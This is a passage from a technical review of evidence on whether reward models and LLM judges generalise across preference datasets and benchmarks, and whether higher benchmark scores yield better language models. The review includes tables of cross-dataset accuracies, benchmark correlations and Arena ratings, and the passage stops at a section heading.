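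The researchers discussed here write mainly about reward models, so the predictions about language-model tests in the table below extend their arguments.

| Question | General quality | Training setup | Diverse preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what a reward model learns from one dataset hold on another? | Yes, if the data is broad and the labels are careful. | Accuracy may hold, but says little about how well the reward model will train a given policy. | Only if the two groups of judges want similar things. |
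| Do reward-model tests rank the same models alike? | Mostly. Disagreement points to a flawed test or to tuning on one test. | They may, but agreement does not make them good guides to reinforcement learning. | They agree on correctness and diverge where taste decides. |
| Does a higher test score lead to a better language model? | Usually, so a cheap test can guide the choice. | Often with best-of-N. With reinforcement learning, it depends on the policy, prompts and algorithm. | Only if the people judging the language model share the test's standard. |
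| Do language-model tests rank the same models alike? | Mostly, because better models give better answers to most prompts. | Gains from tuning show up mainly on tasks that resemble the training prompts. | Rankings change with the voters or the judge, especially on open-ended prompts. |
| Why do scores fail to carry over? | Wrong labels, narrow data and weak tests. | A poor match between the reward model and its use. | Real differences in what people want, which better labels cannot remove. |

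## Whether what is learned from one preference dataset holds on another

A reward model trained on one preference dataset usually predicts the preferences in another better than chance, but less accurately than a reward model trained on that other dataset. The gap depends mostly on which two datasets are used, and training on more pairs from the first does little to narrow it.

### More pairs or more relevant pairs

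In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a set of Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. More training data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but the size of the gain varied widely between datasets. Models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10 to 25% of the pairs, while those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half.

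On RewardBench, the choice of dataset mattered more than its size. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the starting model, UltraFeedback gave the best Chat scores at every training size and SafeRLHF gave the best Safety scores. Shen and colleagues also report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on the Safety section, though they don't name it. If so, the smaller training set did better on the kind of prompt it was built for, which doesn't show that quality matters more than quantity in general.

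Training on HH-RLHF gave the best results on the Reasoning section, but most of these reward models were too weak on Reasoning and Chat Hard for differences between datasets to mean much.

### Why random label errors do little damage

When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, their Llama 2 7B reward model kept only 78.9% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF. If that peak was 70%, accuracy fell to about 55%, which is close to guessing. They describe reward models as unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped, which is too strong for some of their results, including this one.

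Still, most models held up well, and there is a simple reason. Let $q$ be the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B, and flip a share $p$ of the labels at random. A now wins with probability

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $p$ is below one half, A is still preferred. If $q$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.3, then $q'$ is 0.66. The score gap that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, so the reward model needs more data to learn it, but A still scores higher.

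These are also the numbers from the earlier example, in which 70% of voters like short answers and 30% like detailed ones. Bradley-Terry training cannot distinguish a careless judge from a divided population, because both produce the same labels. A reward model that is largely unaffected by random errors will therefore be largely unaffected by a minority's preferences too. Its tolerance of noise helps only on a test with the same judges.

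### A test across three datasets

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model on each of three datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The number in brackets is the model's gain over guessing, as a share of the gain made by the model trained on the same dataset as the test pairs.

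| Test pairs | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Skywork (80,000 pairs) | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2 (100%) | 61.9 (54%) | 58.1 (36%) |
| Skywork | 74.0 (56%) | 92.6 (100%) | 82.6 (77%) |
| UltraFeedback | 71.1 (68%) | 71.7 (70%) | 81.1 (100%) |

The raw accuracies are misleading when read down a column because some datasets are easier to predict than others. Skywork's pairs are much easier than HH-RLHF's, and a model trained on them got 92.6%. So although the HH-RLHF model scored higher on Skywork's pairs than on held-out pairs from its own dataset, this doesn't show perfect transfer.

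The shares in brackets allow for noisy labels. If a fraction $c$ of the test labels is right and the label errors are independent of the reward model's errors, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy that exceeds one half by $(2c-1)(a-\tfrac{1}{2})$. Dividing one reward model's excess by another's on the same test cancels the factor $2c-1$, so noisy labels lower both scores without changing the ratio.

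By this measure, reward models kept between about a third and three-quarters of the available advantage. Skywork and UltraFeedback carried over to each other fairly well. The weakest result was UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF, at 36%, while HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback reached 68%. One likely reason for the weak result is that part of HH-RLHF rewards refusals, which a model can hardly learn from UltraFeedback's four aspects of quality. Nikulkov doesn't report the helpful and harmless parts separately, so this remains a guess. HH-RLHF also differs from the other two in its judges, its prompts and the models that wrote its answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

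Nikulkov repeated the test with a new training method, which teaches the reward model to predict its final score from each partial answer. Nikulkov says the resulting models generalise at least as well as the baseline, and this held in four of the six cross-dataset tests. The largest gain was from 71.7% to 75.4%, for models trained on Skywork and tested on UltraFeedback. Accuracy fell in the other two tests, including from 58.1% to 56.5% for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on HH-RLHF. The average gain was 0.7 points, and the paper gives no error bars. Training on the same dataset used for testing raised accuracy by 9 to 19 points, so the data matters far more than the training method here.

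### What the pool of answers does to a reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, offer a mathematical account of why a learned reward might not carry over. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two pools. Write $p_+$ for the frequency of an answer among the chosen ones and $p_-$ for its frequency among the rejected ones. Up to a constant for each prompt, Bradley-Terry training then recovers

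$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

The score a reward model learns therefore depends on who wrote the answers as well as on who judged them. Suppose a judge cares only about correctness, and strong models, which often use headings, wrote most of the good answers in a dataset. Headings appear in 30% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones. A reward model whose only input is whether an answer has headings would give answers with them a score of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and answers without them $\ln(0.7/0.9) \approx -0.25$. In a second dataset with the same judge, strong models wrote both answers in each pair, and headings appear in 30% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones. The correct gap between the two scores is then zero, so the higher score that the first reward model gives to headings is useless on the second dataset.

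The independence condition often fails in practice. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of making one answer by editing the other, which is how the buggy programs in Code-Preference-Pairs were made. In such cases the Bradley-Terry model may not fit the preferences, and training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to the comparisons that appear most often in the dataset. Two datasets that record identical preferences but compare different answers can therefore produce different scores.

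### Connectivity

A dataset can also leave some comparisons undecided. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity. Let $f$ and $g$ be any two reward models that training could produce, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the score gaps they assign to a pair of answers. Connectivity is the lowest possible ratio between their disagreement on the training comparisons and their disagreement on the test comparisons:

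$$\lambda = \inf_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

If $\lambda$ is zero, two reward models can agree on every training comparison (or come arbitrarily close) and still disagree on the test. Take four answers to one prompt and a dataset that only compares A with B and C with D:

| Reward model | A | B | C | D |
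|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Reward models f and g both put A ahead of B by 1 and C ahead of D by 1, so they have the same training loss. But f ranks A and B above C and D, while g ranks them below. No number of extra A–B and C–D labels would settle which model is right. Labels comparing B with C would, because f puts B ahead by 1 and g puts C ahead by 3.

Suppose the test uses all six possible pairs equally often, and the reward model can give the answers any scores. Connectivity is 0 if training uses only the two original comparisons. It rises to 0.29 if training compares A with B, B with C and C with D equally often, and to 1 if training covers all six pairs equally often. The chain of three comparisons links every answer to every other, but the errors in each comparison add up in the estimated difference between A and D.

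Most preference datasets compare only a few answers to each prompt. Their comparisons are connected through features that the reward model detects in many answers. Suppose a reward model has just two features, tone and correctness, which vary independently. If test pairs differ equally in both, and training pairs differ as much as test pairs in tone but only a hundredth as much in correctness (both measured as squared differences), connectivity is 0.01. The training data then provides a lot of information about how to weigh tone and almost none about how to weigh correctness.

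Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to $1/\lambda$, on the error in test score gaps. An error reverses a ranking only if it exceeds the true gap, so wide true gaps also help accuracy. In a simulation with 16 items, they varied how good the rejected answers were. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when the rejected answers were nearly always terrible or nearly always almost as good as the best. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

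They then tried the idea on real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from Skywork-Reward-V2:

| Training dataset | Learned score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
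| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Stanford Human Preferences prepared a reward model for chatbot answers better than HH-RLHF did, even though its labels are Reddit votes on comments that people wrote. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its high connectivity, and the weaker results of HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF to their focus on safety. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger score gaps, although its connectivity was lower than that of the Reddit data.

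This explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to test it well. The two factors could explain almost any order of accuracies. SafeRLHF had both lower connectivity and smaller gaps than HH-RLHF, and scored slightly higher, though the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. The gaps were also measured using the learned reward model, and can be large because that model is overconfident.

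The new labels apply a single standard to the test, which improves on Nikulkov's grid. But "accuracy" now means agreement with Skywork-Reward-V2, whose training pool included UltraFeedback, so the results may favour UltraFeedback. The four training sets kept their original labels. Relabelling them with the same judge would have shown how much of the loss comes from different answers and how much from different labelling standards.

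### Reward models and LLM judges on new prompts

A general-purpose LLM judge doesn't depend on a particular preference dataset the way a reward model does, so it might do better on unfamiliar prompts. RewardBench 2 allows a rough comparison because about 70% of its prompts were previously unreleased. The medians below come from the 21 leading entries published by Malik and colleagues, excluding two LMUnit models, which are specialised judges.

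| Domain | 15 reward models | 4 general-purpose judges (Gemini and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| Precise instructions | 42.8 | 56.0 |
| Maths | 69.9 | 80.1 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 89.9 |
| Focus | 95.4 | 85.2 |
| Ties | 79.4 | 81.0 |

The judges scored about 10 points higher than the reward models on maths and 13 points higher on precise instructions, where a judge can work through the problem or check the rule before answering. The reward models scored 10 points higher on spotting answers to a slightly different prompt. Neither type carries over better in general. The comparison puts the reward models at a disadvantage because several have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the Gemini and Claude models are probably far larger.

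The base model affects what a reward model learns from its data. Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 84.1 when built on Llama 3.1 8B, but 78.4 on Qwen3 8B. Nearly half of the difference came from scores on precise instructions (66.3 against 50.0), while the maths scores were nearly equal. A result from one base model therefore can't be attributed to the Skywork data alone.

Combining datasets is a more reliable way to improve performance on new prompts, as Malik and colleagues found when they trained on two preference mixtures together. This result would follow from the connectivity argument if each mixture covered comparisons the other lacked.

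### Training a policy directly on the pairs

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so the evidence has to come from the tuned language model. Djuhera and colleagues trained on five preference datasets with identical settings and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and code. They started mainly from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which they had instruction-tuned on Ai2's Tülu data, and later added six other models.

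| DPO dataset | Llama average | Qwen average | Rank among the five, across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruction tuning only) | 50.09 | 56.55 | – |
| Tülu 3 mix | 53.96 | 59.56 | Always 1st |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 | 2nd to 5th |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 | 2nd or 3rd |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 | 3rd to 5th |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 4th or 5th |

The Tülu mix came first on every model. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on Tülu's instruction data, which could have made its preference pairs a better fit for them, but the other six models came from developers who had used different instruction data. The Tülu mix is also by far the largest of the five datasets, and Djuhera and colleagues trained on each one in full, so its lead may owe as much to size as to the quality of its pairs.

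The order below first place varied more across models. ORPO came second on Llama and Qwen but last on two 3-billion-parameter models, SmolLM3 and Instella. On SmolLM3, DPO on three of the five datasets made the model slightly worse. Some gaps are tiny, such as the 0.28 points between HelpSteer and the code dataset on Llama, and could easily be noise.

The code dataset ranked last on Llama but fourth on Qwen because it lowered scores on two non-programming benchmarks only on Llama. It raised scores on HumanEval's programming tasks by about 12 points on both models. On Llama, however, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) fell from 55.0 to 45.1 and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) fell from 60.4 to 53.4. Both scores rose slightly on Qwen.

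### Selecting pairs from all five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, by choosing pairs from all five datasets. The selection used their prompt ratings from Llama 3.3 70B and their answer scores from FsfairX, and took three rounds:

1. Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that is more than "very easy", and with a chosen answer that FsfairX scores above the rejected one. Within each dataset, drop the quarter with the lowest-scoring chosen answers. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth. Then remove duplicates. This left 170,000 pairs.
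2. Add 17,000 maths and code pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label.
3. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen answers, even if the prompt was only average.

The first version barely beat the Tülu mix on Llama, at 54.16 against 53.96, and did worse on instruction following and code. The final version averaged 56.04 on Llama and 62.05 on Qwen, which is 2.1 and 2.5 points above the Tülu mix, with 30% fewer pairs. It also beat the Tülu mix on the other six models.

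The first version already agreed with a reward model, so agreement alone wasn't enough. Djuhera and colleagues attribute its weakness to a shortage of information-seeking prompts, which made up 28.5% of the pairs, compared with 48.6% in the Tülu mix. But elsewhere in the paper they give Tülu's share as 38%, so the size of the shortage is unclear. The last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the mixture, raised the Llama average by 0.7 points, which is odd for so small an addition.

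Part of the gain may come from tuning UltraMix to the benchmarks. Djuhera and colleagues decided what to add after seeing which benchmarks the first version did badly on, then reported the final version's scores on the same benchmarks. They made those decisions using Llama and Qwen, where the gains over Tülu were largest. The gains on the six other models were somewhat smaller, at 1.1 to 1.9 points, so the improvement did carry over to new models. But all eight models were tested on the same 14 benchmarks, so it is unclear how much UltraMix would help on benchmarks that weren't used to design it.

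## Whether reward-model benchmarks rank the same models alike

Reward-model tests mostly agree on which models are bad, but much less on which of the good ones is best. Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 among five tests, largely because the tests agreed on the bad models. They trained all 17 reward models themselves, with the same code and one or both of two preference mixtures, and deliberately trained three on pairs with flipped labels. One of those three scored 21.9% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

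All of the correlations are lower when recalculated from the published scores without the three flipped models. Each cell below shows the correlation for all 17 models on the left and for the remaining 14 on the right.

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, correctness | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RewardBench** | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.69 | 0.97 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.26 |
| **RewardBench 2** | | 0.96 → 0.78 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.46 |
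| **RM-Bench** | | | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.53 |
| **PPE, correctness** | | | | 0.93 → 0.63 |

The two versions of RewardBench still agree closely, but a model's RewardBench score is now a poor guide to how well it predicts human votes. Part of this drop in agreement comes from the narrow range of human preference scores. The 14 models score between 59.5 and 63.5 on human preference, compared with 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2, so small errors affect their order more. But PPE has about 16,000 votes, which gives each score a margin of error of less than a point, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

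### Gains that show up on one test

Training data can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Three of the reward models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT and used the same learning rate for one pass over the data. Two used the Tülu 3 preference mix and apparently differ only in their random seed, while the third used the 80,000 Skywork pairs:

| Test | Tülu 3 mix, run 1 | Tülu 3 mix, run 2 | Skywork pairs |
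|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.8 | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| PPE, human preference | 63.5 | 63.4 | 61.0 |

Switching to the Skywork pairs raised the RewardBench score by more than eight points and lowered the human-preference score by about two and a half. Across their experiments, Malik and colleagues found that the Skywork data helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while the Tülu 3 mix helped more with factuality. RewardBench tests safety and off-topic answers heavily, so training data that suits the test can produce this result without any cheating.

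Scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlate less strongly for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues suspect tuning to the first version, but the correlation may also be weaker simply because the leading models in this group score close together near the top of that version. A narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even without tuning.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 leading open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, average scores on newer tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. Across the eight of these models in their main results, all older than Skywork-Reward-V2, RewardBench scores correlate closely with scores on PPE's human votes (0.91), RMB (0.89) and RewardBench 2 (0.84), but less closely with those on JudgeBench (0.63), PPE's correctness half (0.24) and RM-Bench (0.07).

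This is almost the opposite of the pattern in Ai2's 14 models, where human preference was the measure that disagreed with the others. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but style probably explains the RM-Bench result. The five models that scored above 93 on RewardBench got between 42% and 54% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The three below 91 got between 56% and 63%. Scoring elaborate answers higher could hurt a model on RM-Bench and help it on PPE's human votes, since Chatbot Arena voters also prefer such answers.

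Contamination can also raise a score on one test alone. Version 0.1 of the Skywork pairs overlapped with a test set, and Skywork later released a cleaned version 0.2. Skywork's reward models labelled v0.2 score slightly lower on RewardBench 2 than their predecessors, at 75.3 against 75.8 for the Gemma model and 71.8 against 73.1 for the Llama model. These small differences are consistent with the fact that most of RewardBench 2's prompts were new, so overlap with an older test should not have helped much there. They don't measure how much the overlap raised scores on the test it affected.

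### What Skywork-Reward-V2 adds

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest evidence that one reward model can do well on very different tests. Liu and colleagues trained versions from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs they kept. The table compares three of them with INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that had the best average among earlier open reward models:

| Test | INF-ORM 70B | V2, Qwen3 0.6B | V2, Qwen3 8B | V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
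|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 64.2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 68.3 | 75.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 74.4 | 82.6 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 80.0 |

Some of these results suggest that all seven tests measure a shared general quality. The Llama 8B model scores higher than the Qwen 8B model on all seven, including RewardBench 2. Larger models also score higher than smaller ones of the same family, except on JudgeBench, where the 4B Qwen model scores below the 1.7B one. An experimental version of the Llama 8B model, which also trained on discarded pairs with their labels swapped, gained 1.4 to 3.8 points on each test.

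The smallest model is harder to explain this way. It beats INF-ORM by about four points on RMB and PPE's correctness half, but trails it by 10 points on RewardBench and 15 on RewardBench 2. About half of the 15-point gap comes from the Ties domain, which covers questions with several right answers and where the small model scores 34.0. The gap is still nearly eight points without Ties, so a general difference in quality can't explain the results on all these tests.

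Broad coverage may also explain the high scores, since the training pool draws on more than 40 public sources and may include pairs that resemble those in most tests. The Llama 8B model's lead over INF-ORM is smallest on RewardBench, where neither has much room to improve. The next smallest lead, 7.6 points, is on RewardBench 2, whose prompts were mostly unreleased. On the other five tests, the lead ranges from 9.8 to 19.0 points. This pattern fits the coverage explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tests also differ in difficulty and format.

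On JudgeBench, the Llama 8B model beat o3-mini at its highest effort setting on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) but lost on reasoning (75.5 to 89.8) and coding (78.6 to 100). Training on 26 million pairs seems to help more with recognising false statements than with solving problems.

The results suggest that a reward model's benchmark scores reflect both general quality and strengths specific to each test. They can't show how much of that general quality would carry over to unfamiliar data. One way to find out would be to remove every source that resembles a particular test from the training data, retrain the model, and measure how far its score on that test falls.

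### Rankings of LLM judges

Developers use the same tests to choose LLM judges, and those rankings can change even more. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 general-purpose models as judges on JudgeBench, RewardBench and the human comparisons collected for MT-Bench. They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement with the labels for chance:

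$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with 80% of the labels has a kappa of 0.6. These are some of the ranks:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
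| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Norman and colleagues say that two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked in the top three on all three tests, but in their figures Opus is fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place. Llama 3.3 70B's rank changed the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

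JudgeBench and RewardBench rank all 21 judges similarly (Spearman's rho = 0.89), but MT-Bench's rank correlation with either is only about 0.50. The diverse-preferences view predicts this split, because MT-Bench's labels record people's preferences, while those on the other two mostly reflect checkable faults. The eight older reward models are a counterexample, though, because among them RewardBench scores matched human votes much better than they matched PPE's correctness labels.

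The large changes in rank are partly due to close scores on MT-Bench, as well as to taste. The 21 judges' kappas range from only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. The judges ranked 9th to 17th on MT-Bench are only about 0.02 apart, so tiny differences can move a judge several places. But close scores don't explain Llama 3.3 70B's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench, which is far below the 0.60 of GLM-5 in 11th place. Llama predicts people's preferences about as well as much stronger judges do, but it is much worse at spotting wrong answers.

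A model's rank also depends on the measure used. Claude Sonnet 4 is 13th on MT-Bench by kappa but 6th by raw agreement, probably because raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could. The ranks might differ with reasoning on, especially on JudgeBench's harder problems.

### Resistance to answer order

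A judge's overall accuracy combines several abilities, some of which may carry over better than others. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored these abilities separately for seven judges on six benchmarks: MT-Bench, RewardBench, JudgeBench, LLMBar, JudgeBench-Pro (an altered JudgeBench meant to trigger judges' biases) and their own JudgeREVA, in which each wrong answer contains one known type of error.

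Rankings were most consistent for resistance to answer order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.87 over all pairs of tests (range 0.71 to 1.00). Li and colleagues conclude that rankings on this quality carry over between tests, while those on content, such as detecting factual or logical errors, carry over only in part.

However, their measure also depends on accuracy. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so an accurate judge will score well even on a test where order hardly matters. The data from Norman and colleagues include a purer measure of order effects, the share of pairs on which a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. For the 17 judges with this measure, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is 0.66, compared with 0.49 when the same judges are ranked by kappa. So resistance to order effects seems to carry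 over somewhat better than general agreement with the labels, but less well than 0.87 suggests.

The evidence that content carries over worse is also thin. Most of the six tests don't label the type of error, so Li and colleagues had to substitute whole subject areas, such as JudgeBench's knowledge questions for factual errors. In their scores, the rank correlation between JudgeBench and a hard subset of JudgeREVA is 0.74 for factual errors, 0.75 for logical errors and 0.64 for resistance to order effects. With seven judges, these differences are too small to show which quality carries over best.

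Only JudgeREVA directly measures how well judges catch omissions, such as a missing exception to a legal rule. On a subset of hard pairs that Li and colleagues selected without looking at the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy (76.3%) but caught only 36.7% of omissions. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth overall, at 68.3%, but caught 56.7%. The omission scores are very uncertain because they come from just 30 pairs, but if the difference is real, two tests with different mixes of errors could favour different judges.

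### What a one-point or ten-point gap means

A one-point gap between two reward models should usually count as a tie. The two runs on the Tülu 3 mix used the same published recipe but differed by 1.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.0 on PPE's correctness half. A typical RewardBench 2 average is also uncertain by roughly two points either way because the number of prompts is limited.

Among the 14 models from Malik and colleagues that had normal labels, eight pairs are separated by a point or less on RewardBench 2, leaving out one exact tie. The order of these pairs on the other four tests matched RewardBench 2 in 20 of 32 comparisons, where guessing would match about 16. Another 27 pairs are at least ten points apart on RewardBench 2. Their order matched in 80 of 81 comparisons on RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness half, but in only 20 of 27 on PPE's human votes.

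A ten-point gap is therefore good evidence of how two models will rank on other correctness tests and weaker evidence of how they will rank on human preference, at least for models this similar. The same few models appear in many of the pairs, so the counts are less conclusive than they look. When models differ in training data and base model, even a larger gap can reverse, as it did for INF-ORM and the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

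A small gap between two judges on one benchmark can also be much larger on another. On JudgeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer in both presentation orders on 68.3% of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 66.4%. On JudgeBench-Pro, the figures were 34.5% and 15.6%. All seven judges ranked in the same order on both tests, but a developer who chose Haiku because it was only two points behind on JudgeBench would have lost 19 points on JudgeBench-Pro's altered pairs.

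## Whether a higher benchmark score yields a better language model

A reward model with a higher test score usually gives better results in best-of-N sampling. For training, a very low score is a useful warning, but among reasonably good reward models the score is a poor guide to which will produce the best policy. Researchers tested this by using reward models with known scores to select answers or train policies, then measuring the results.

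### Early tests with RewardBench and RMB

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, then reused its 2,733 distinct prompts for best-of-N sampling and PPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Using the same prompts should have favoured the benchmark. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give policies of different quality, and a change of prompts can't explain those differences. However, the PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so errors in the reward scores could shape the policy more than most developers would allow.

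Zhou and colleagues checked RMB with best-of-5 sampling. Each reward model picked one of five answers to every prompt, and the team scored the picks on MixEval-Hard (difficult questions with reference answers), Arena-Hard and AdvBench (harmful requests). In some runs one language model wrote all five answers, and in others five small models wrote one each. The resulting rankings of reward models correlated positively with RMB's rankings but only poorly with RewardBench's. The correlation with RMB was generally stronger for its lists than for its pairs.

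They also tried giving more weight to test pairs on which two large language models voted consistently, but this did not improve the predictions. They left out PPO because it is slow and unstable, so they did not test whether RMB's lists are a guide to training. Their results support the lists as a guide to best-of-N, which is almost the same task.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues extended the experiment to include human votes. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became "chosen", and an answer from a random position in its ranking became "rejected", with the same random positions used for all nine. The team then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO.

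For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine tuned models and three untouched Llama models without seeing their names. They cast 12,190 votes:

| Reward model that labelled the data | Accuracy on PPE's correctness half | Arena rating after DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
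| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *None (untouched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best tuned model scored 38 points higher than the untuned one, so it would win about 55% of their comparisons. The intervals overlap for 17 of the 36 pairs of tuned models, so the votes mainly separate four reward models that helped from four that made no clear difference or did slight harm, with ArmoRM in between. Nemotron came last despite its 340 billion parameters.

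Pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team scored each reward model by its weaker prompt categories. A reward model's ability to reproduce the human ranking of 20 language models barely predicted the ratings. This is unsurprising because the answers in this experiment all came from one language model.

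RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. But Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign.

With only nine reward models, even the best correlation is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The 0.77 is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of many correlations. The team compared 49 combinations of measure and prompt category on the human-preference half alone. Removing a single reward model can also change a correlation substantially. In the table above, correctness accuracy has a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena rating, but only 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

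The setup also gave the human-preference half an advantage. Its test pairs and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and visitors to the same site judged the results. The 0.77 therefore applies to a case where the test, training prompts and final judges all match. When the team corrected the final ratings for style, their correlations with human-preference scores fell slightly, but their correlations with correctness scores stayed the same.

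The results also cover only one base model and one algorithm, DPO. This algorithm requires little of a reward model, because the reward model labels a fixed set of answers once and does not have to score new answers as the policy changes.

Five of the nine reward models also appear in RMB's published results. RMB ranks Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B first among the five, but DPO on that model's labels lowered Llama's score by two points. Anyone who relied on RMB to choose among them would have chosen poorly, though five models are too few to establish much.

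### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

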